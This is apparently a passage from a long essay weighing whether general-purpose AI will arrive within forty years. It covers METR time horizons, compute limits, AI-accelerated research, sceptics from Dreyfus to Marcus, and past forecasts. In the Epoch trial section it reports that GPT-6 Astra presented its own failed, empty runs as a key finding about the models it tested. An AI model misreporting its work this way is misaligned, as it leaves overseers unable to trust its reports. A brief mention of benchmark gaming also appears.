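At four months per doubling, AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2029, about three years from now. At seven months it would get there in late 2031, and at two years, in early 2045. The first row of the table shows this calculation. The other rows show the results if the real target is a hundred years of work, or if the true starting point is only twelve minutes.

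| Start | Target | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | At 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 2,000 hours | 9.3 | 3.1 years | 5.4 years | 19 years |
| 3.1 hours | 200,000 hours | 16.0 | 5.3 years | 9.3 years | 32 years |
| 12 minutes | 2,000 hours | 13.3 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years | 27 years |

Every date in the table falls within forty years. For AI to remain unable to do year-long tasks until 2066, the doubling time would have to average more than four years, about eight times the long-run figure. Whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven matters a great deal to a government planning for 2030, but it barely affects the forty-year claim. That claim depends on whether an AI that can do a year-long software task can also do nearly everything else.

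The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, built a more elaborate model on the same measure. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the 80% time horizon that such a system would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for that requirement as one year, with the horizon doubling every four months. The model then relates the horizon to "effective compute", which combines training compute with the efficiency of algorithms, and projects when developers will have enough. In the model, AI that helps with coding also speeds up the search for better algorithms, so progress can be self-reinforcing.

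The forecast depends less on the required horizon than on whether the doubling time changes. Raising the requirement from one year to three adds about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's rate. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the 9.3 doublings take 25 months instead of 37, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, they take 57 months. An infinite horizon makes some sense, because a person who can carry out a ten-year project can probably carry out a twenty-year one.

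Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to what the forecasters care about, but harder to measure from outside the companies.

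### Whether the inputs can keep growing

A trend continues only if its causes continue. AI has improved partly because of increases in computing power, data, researchers and money, and none of these can grow at recent rates for forty years. If a developer spent $1 billion on a training run and quadrupled the budget every year, then after nine increases one run would cost more than the whole world now produces in a year.

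Scaling has more room to continue in the short run. In 2024 Epoch AI examined limits from power, chips, data and delays inside the hardware in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* and concluded that training runs about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chip production were the tightest limits, and data was the most uncertain. Whether anyone would pay for such runs was a separate question, but AI revenue has since made that easier to imagine. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold a year past $10 billion, though that rate cannot last long either.

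Data looked like the input most likely to run out, because the supply of human-written text is limited. Developers have partly overcome this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen text after their initial training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

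Reinforcement learning may also have made recent growth look more sustainable than it is. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer who raises that share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much compute for this training without buying more chips, but can do so only once. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, likewise expect growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, before counting any help from AI.

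The forty-year claim could still be true if growth in the inputs slows, since even a two-year doubling time leads to year-long tasks by 2045. But a forecaster who expects that slowdown has a reason to give the next ten or fifteen years a higher yearly chance of arrival than the decades after them.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If money and staff grow more slowly, AI might make up the difference by doing the research itself. The most detailed evidence that it has begun to do so comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models had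 improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

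Outsiders cannot check the most important step because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The estimate also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

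A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total:

required speed-up in algorithms = 2 + (growth from compute / growth from algorithms)

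The required algorithmic speed-up is 2.5 if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 if they contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so an algorithmic speed-up of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is about 10 times as much labour. Anthropic staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about 12.

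The agreement between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a controlled comparison, found a smaller effect, though it measured something different. People with a newer Anthropic model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one. That 1.8-fold gain from changing models comes from one programming task in a pilot, and it leaves out whatever the older model already contributed. The square-root relation also makes a runaway harder to sustain, because each further doubling of algorithmic progress needs four times the labour unless experiments become cheaper.

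Anthropic's acceleration may be a single boost from a technique that had already sped up OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread with entries added after METR's assessment appeared, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it rose by about the same factor. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably helped to start the acceleration, and its reasons for thinking that AI now sustains it are redacted. Another year of data would help, because a boost from one technique should not repeat itself, while help from steadily better AI should grow.

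A similar argument rests on OpenAI's figures. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots this loss for 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

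gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a duller cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and in early 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Broader measures of ability also did not show the break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. Until someone rules out the backlog, the fall in loss is weak evidence that AI is accelerating research, though it is good evidence that this kind of training has not run out of improvements.

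AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas, so even a large acceleration would not mean that AI had taken over the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September and that its researchers were running more experiments, but that people still chose the priorities. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as those measures of activity. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The evidence supports an acceleration of uncertain size at one company at least, but does not yet show AI replacing the people who decide what to try.

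### Whether long software tasks amount to general ability

METR warns against reading its horizon as a measure of general ability. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, because the people METR times lack the background a regular employee has. The tasks are also tidy and scored automatically, and agents do worse on messier work or when people judge the whole result. Horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

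Inside AI companies, AI's performance on real work appears to fall far short of what METR's measure would predict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of that measure with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. The extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about twelve and nine minutes. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

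If succeeding about half the time is enough, OpenAI's agents can handle far longer tasks than a twelve-minute horizon suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. So agents can do many long tasks and still be unreliable on fairly short ones, and that unreliability would matter more to an employer who wanted to leave them unsupervised.

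A lower starting point is not enough to support the sceptic's case. As the last row of the earlier table shows, year-long tasks are 13.3 doublings away from a horizon of twelve minutes, or about eight years at seven months per doubling. Naam's stronger objection is that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmark's. If that continued, the benchmark's doubling time would be the wrong one to use, and the companies have published too few months of data to establish another.

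Some abilities may not follow the same trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that called for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff thought useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's capability index, met the standard for employees.

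Reinforcement learning helps to explain the pattern. It works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, and such tasks are also easy to put in a benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers train heavily on the kinds of tasks METR uses, for commercial reasons, so the measure reflects their priorities and may be a poor guide to progress on other tasks. Optimists can reply that developers will turn to other kinds of work once those become the most profitable, and that models have improved at judgement without special training in it. Informed people differ mainly on whether present methods can produce general-purpose AI or whether it requires a scientific idea that nobody has had yet.

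### What could stop it

War, a collapse in investment or a political decision could halt progress before general-purpose AI arrives. Forecasters often leave out such events, as Lifland and colleagues do in their forecast for 2027.

Senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic now take the idea of a deliberate slowdown seriously. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each developer would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared limits but points out that pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by other means, and could use the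 time to find better training methods.

A pause would also have to last several decades, or be permanent, to make the forty-year claim false. If AI that can do year-long tasks is five years of normal progress away, a ten-year halt would delay it to the early 2040s.

The doubling time matters more for this premise than for the others, because slower progress leaves more time for something to go wrong. Suppose the chance of a permanent stop is 1% a year. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach year-long tasks in 5.4 years, and progress would have about a 95% chance of lasting that long. At two years per doubling, it would take 19 years, and the chance would be 83%. If general-purpose AI needs the full forty years, the chance falls to 67%.

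## The argument from unresolved science

Growth in computing power and in the length of tasks matters much less if general-purpose AI depends on a scientific idea that nobody has had yet. Sceptics have argued since the 1960s that it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence depends on something that nobody yet understands.
2. Building larger versions of present systems will not supply it.
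3. Nobody can schedule a scientific discovery.
4. So nobody should expect general-purpose AI within the next forty years.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, even if all of them are true.

### Why an unknown date is not a late date

A discovery that nobody can schedule might come next year or in 2150, so a sceptic should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, including a fair share within the next forty years. Suppose the sceptic has no idea how hard the missing discovery is, and thinks its yearly chance is equally likely to be 10%, 2% or 0.2%. The chance of making it within forty years is then the average of 99%, 55% and 8%, which is 54%. This is close to Karnofsky's 50% by 2060.

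Sceptics who argue for a late date need another premise, and the most natural one is that researchers have worked on AI since about 1956 without making the necessary discovery. Seventy years without it make the higher estimates of the yearly chance of discovery much harder to believe.

| Yearly chance of the discovery | Chance within forty years | Weight at the start | Weight after seventy years without it |
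|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 33% | 78% |

With the new weights, the chance of the discovery in the next forty years falls from 54% to 18%. This is a respectable sceptical forecast, but it depends on the three rates chosen at the start. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of the discovery within the next m years is then m / (n + m + 1). With n = 70 and m = 40, that is 40/111, or 36%.

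Both calculations give 1960 and 2025 the same chance of producing the discovery, although far more people and money went into AI in 2025. If half of all AI research ever done took place in the last ten years, another forty years at that pace would produce twice as much research as has been done so far. Laplace's rule, applied to units of effort instead of years, then gives about a 67% chance of the discovery within those forty years.

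Another possible premise is that several discoveries are missing. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being made in any year. If general-purpose AI needs only one, the chance of having it within forty years is 87%. If it needs three and researchers can look for them all at once, the chance is 66%. If researchers can't start on the next until they have made the last, the chance is 32%. A sceptic who thinks the discoveries must be made in order therefore has a much better case than one who thinks only that there are several.

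The boldest addition to this argument is the claim that no computer could ever have the missing ingredient. If true, that would settle the question, but it is a claim about what computers can do and needs a separate argument.

Engineers may also be able to build general intelligence without understanding it. Human intelligence evolved without anyone designing it from a theory, and engineers already train neural networks whose inner workings they cannot explain.

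### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first well-known version of the argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND. Early programs had proved simple theorems and played simple games, and then progress had slowed. Dreyfus thought this was because the programs had no counterpart to people's ability to keep a whole situation at the edge of their attention, tell its essential features from accidental ones, and live with ambiguity. He argued that the early successes were no evidence that the rest would follow, since by that standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

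Dreyfus went further in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers of the time assumed that they could write down what people know as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that much of it is know-how, which people have because they have bodies and needs and are always in some situation where certain things matter to them. If nobody can formalise this know-how, adding more facts and rules won't help. The argument has less force against modern neural networks, which learn from examples and don't depend on programmers writing the rules down.

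Dreyfus believed that strong chess players first sense which part of the board matters and only then count out moves, and that programs without this sense would remain weak. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play, but the machine won without the human ability he thought the task required, and this has happened again since.

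James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He identified the "combinatorial explosion" as its main obstacle. A program that considers b options at each of n steps has b^n sequences to examine. Chess offers about 35 moves a turn, so looking ten turns ahead, counting both players' turns, means examining nearly 3 million billion sequences. Each further turn multiplies the work by 35, so a computer that doubled in speed every year would gain one turn about every five years. Lighthill thought programs escaped the explosion only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He saw a future for industrial automation and for computer models of the brain, but little for the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. The chess master David Levy complained the same year of a lack of conceptual progress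 in his own field.

Researchers got around Lighthill's obstacle by having the machine learn which options deserve attention. DeepMind's AlphaGo did this well enough to beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, forty-three years after Lighthill's report. Anyone who read Dreyfus in 1965 or Lighthill in 1973 and concluded that general-purpose AI would not arrive within forty years was right. Whether the same reasoning holds for the forty years from 2026 depends on what is still missing.

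### What today's sceptics think is missing

For the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the missing ingredient is the ability to apply a general rule to any case whatever. An example in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* shows the problem. Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would infer "copy whatever you see". The network had learned each digit separately and had never seen a final 1, so it got odd numbers wrong. Marcus has long recommended hybrids that join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. He has also staked money on a list of abilities that AI will still lack, agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

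François Chollet, a software engineer, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. Enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score may reflect only the data. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and created the ARC puzzles to test it. On this account, current systems lack the ability to adapt quickly to something new.

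Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, named a "world model" in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). This is an internal model of how the world works that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. In talks, LeCun has added an argument that language models are bound to fail at long answers. A model writes one word or word-fragment at a time. If each has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer n fragments long is correct is:

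(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of making no errors is 37% over a thousand fragments and less than 0.01% over ten thousand. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that errors can't be undone, because models that can check their work can also go back and fix it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots cannot learn to use their hands from video, because video contains no record of touch or force. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Unlike most sceptics, Brooks also gives dates. In 2018 he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would arrive in 2048.

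Many academics doubt that present methods will lead to general-purpose AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 to assess the field, and also surveyed 475 people. AAAI (2025) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. TechSpot quotes one contributor, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, criticising vast investment in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on. The sample leaned heavily towards academics, who made up 67% of respondents, while 19% worked for companies (van der Weij).

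The question asks about all current approaches, not only language models, but it has no deadline and doesn't define a new approach. A respondent could think that scaling has a 20% chance of success and that, if it fails, a better approach has a 40% chance of producing AGI within forty years. That person belongs to the 76%, yet their overall forecast is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. So most AI researchers can doubt that scaling is enough while large surveys still put the median date for HLMI around the middle of the century.

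On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was sceptical that current models were truly intelligent but still gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

### Famous theorems

Many people expected the great open problems in mathematics to resist AI because solving them seemed to need original insight. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that his colleagues value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams (2026) quotes the remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and describes what happened next.

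In May an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that by mid-November physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

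Almost nobody expected this so soon. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had estimated that AI would take 27 years to solve a problem of this kind. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams adds that superforecasters put the chance of AI solving any further Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%.

Marcus accepts that the Riemann proof is amazing but denies that it amounts to AGI. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that AI could not have done it alone, because a gifted mathematician guided the work over several months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search, beginning with an easier version of the problem and moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. He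 says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Marcus could also fairly say that a neural network working with a symbolic proof checker is close to the hybrid he has been recommending for years.

But the Riemann proof is only one case. OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, which left much less time for human steering than a months-long effort would have. Anyone who thought such problems needed original insight now has to accept either that AI can supply it or that the problems can be solved without it. Either way, AI's supposed lack of insight is a weaker reason than before to expect a long wait.

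The philosopher Toby Ord notes that current systems are starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. A computer can check a proof quickly, but the worth of a new concept may take much longer to become clear. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, covers how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. If so, developers will find it hard to train models for that kind of originality, and nobody will know for some time whether a model has it.

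### Novelty, reliability and judgement

The case for Chollet's candidate has also weakened. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of his test, gives players unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. The model used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio thinks this may fairly reflect how people use the model but makes the comparison with older models unfair. The team that runs the test called the result a real step forward in interactive reasoning but warned that it did not prove general intelligence.

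Evidence on learning from experience is mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that models struggle to improve at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. Results on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, suggest the opposite. Models struggled to beat it in the spring, but by October the best were winning more than nine games in ten at its base difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But the high win rate could come from better planning, without any learning between games.

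Even a low error rate can make a model unreliable over a long job. If a model makes random errors on 3% of steps, it has about an 86% chance of getting five steps in a row right. With nobody to catch mistakes, it would complete a hundred-step job without error about 5% of the time. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has more force for most work than for formal proofs, because most work has no automatic checker.

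Epoch AI tested models on work of this kind by giving them eleven tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results as it would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models met 65% of the requirements. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1, asked to design a chart in the house style, included far too much information. Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

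Someone has to find and repair every fault in such work, so meeting 65% of the requirements can be worth much less than 65% of an employee. But the trial also shows a gap closing, because the researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

No model met the employee standard in the November trial. Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If the October and November scores are comparable, the best model gained 17 points from one version to the next. A sceptic who thinks models can't acquire judgement without a scientific discovery should expect scores to stop rising well short of the standard, and another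 year of trials would help test that prediction.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel previously defended a version of the sceptics' argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work.

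Yet on 13 November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI was a couple of years at most from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. An important reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by 2026 they had solved a Millennium problem. Patel answers Ord's objection by arguing that they did so without being able to ask powerful questions, so this ability may matter less than people thought.

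He then argues that AI research suits these systems better than mathematics does. Mathematicians often value a proof for the understanding it brings, while AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. Systems that search persistently and combine known ideas could therefore make substantial progress. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since several groups already knew about attention, its central technique.

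If AI systems can search for the missing ingredient themselves, a company might speed up the search by buying more computing power. That possibility challenges the premise that nobody can schedule a discovery. Patel can therefore believe that today's models lack something important and still expect it to be found soon.

The doubtful step in the argument is the one from mathematics to AI research. A proof checker gives a definite answer at little cost, but a training method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and large experiments are expensive. GPT-6 Astra misread its own failed runs, and that kind of mistake would send an automated laboratory in the wrong direction. It is also easier to see in hindsight that the components of the transformer already existed than to know which existing components to combine today.

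Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is less convinced than Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. But even Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well within forty years.

### Flight, fission and fusion

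Experts have said before that a technology needed a new discovery. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine would need some new metal or some new force. The same year, after disappointing glider trials, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903, using ordinary materials and a light petrol engine. Newcomb was wrong about what was missing, which turned out to be good wing data and a way to control the aircraft.

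Nuclear fission is a better example of a real gap in knowledge. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The methods he knew did use far more energy than they released. Within days of reading about the speech, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, though he knew of no element that would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in uranium in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942. Rutherford's premises were true, and much like those of today's sceptics, but the first reactor ran nine years after he spoke.

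Controlled fusion, by contrast, has taken much longer than predicted. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way would be found within two decades. Scientists already understood the basic reaction, and engineers had used it in a bomb. Yet no laboratory experiment released more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel until December 2022, and that result was still far from a power station. Progress was slow to produce a power station even though the standard index of performance, which combines the fuel's density, temperature and confinement time, rose about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Fusion is therefore a reason to be cautious about extrapolating trends as well as about trusting experts' predictions.

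These three famous cases show that a technology can arrive soon even when its mechanism is not yet understood, and can take a long time even when it is. They cannot establish how often a missing discovery comes quickly. People remember flight and fission because the doubters were proved wrong so soon, and tend to forget the many doubters who were right. Estimating the rate would require a list of technologies that experts once thought needed a further discovery, compiled without regard to how each turned out.

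The time and money lost in a failed attempt may be a better guide. The Wrights tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel in late 1901, while a large fusion machine can take decades to plan and build. AI researchers can try an idea on a small model in hours, so their situation is more like the Wrights', unless the missing ingredient shows up only in the largest and most expensive training runs. In that case it is more like fusion research.

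## How accurate past forecasts of AI have been

Optimists have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was wrong. People forecasting AI's progress over just a year or two have more often underestimated it. Both records are relevant to the forty-year claim, but they come from different people answering different questions.

### Dates that have passed

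The best-known failed forecast is Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, consulted the original text of this and other early predictions. Later writers often give a different year for Simon's prediction. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

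The last column of this table shows the number of years from each forecast to 2026, divided by the number of years the forecaster expected to wait. These ratios are minimums because general-purpose AI has still not arrived.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Date | Wait so far ÷ expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | 3.3 |
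| Good | 1962 | Machines tackle science's hardest problems: "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | 4.0 |
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | 1.7 |
| Minsky | 1967 | "Within a generation", "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | About 1997 | 2.0 |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1994 | 2.3 |
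| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | 1.7 |

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, first guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gave a central date of 1979 and a range from 1972 to 1989. By 1970 his central date had moved fifteen years, to 1994, though he was then describing a more powerful ultraintelligent machine, which could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

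Simon's sentence is a little less extravagant in context, because he went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. He was separating what machines could do from what employers would find it worth using them for. But the forecast was still wrong, because machines in 1980 were nowhere near able to do all the work a man could do, at any price.

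A famous quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky should probably be excluded from the list of past forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could look after itself on the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky's published forecasts were vaguer. In 1961 he wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," but they had not done so when he died in 2016.

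A forecaster can get the date badly wrong and still be right about the event. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty years. If his forecast about work were wrong by the same factor of four, it would come true in 2040, though one chess match is no basis for correcting other forecasts.

These men did not speak for the whole field. Most early AI papers gave no date. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1961 John McCarthy and Minsky tried and failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after forty hours of study at the time, but might well have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen. Hindsight makes siding with Shannon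 and Pierce look easier than it would have been.

### The 1972 poll

A poll from 1972 is a better guide to what less famous computer scientists expected. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the distribution:

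| Answer | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Wrong by the end of 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong by the end of 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | Right |

The largest group in the 1972 survey was right, and the median answer of fifty years was fairly close for a forecast of AI. If general-purpose AI arrived in 2030, the median would have been eight years too early. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the 1972 scientists expected a longer wait than respondents to almost every later survey, so it is a myth that AI researchers have said "twenty years" every year since the field began.

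The survey is weak evidence that the respondents had much foresight, though. Their answers split fairly evenly between three ranges, which is about what guessing would produce. The form seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected thirty-five years may have ticked fifty. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. Michie wrote that an objective basis for such predictions was "lacking at present".

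### Always twenty years away

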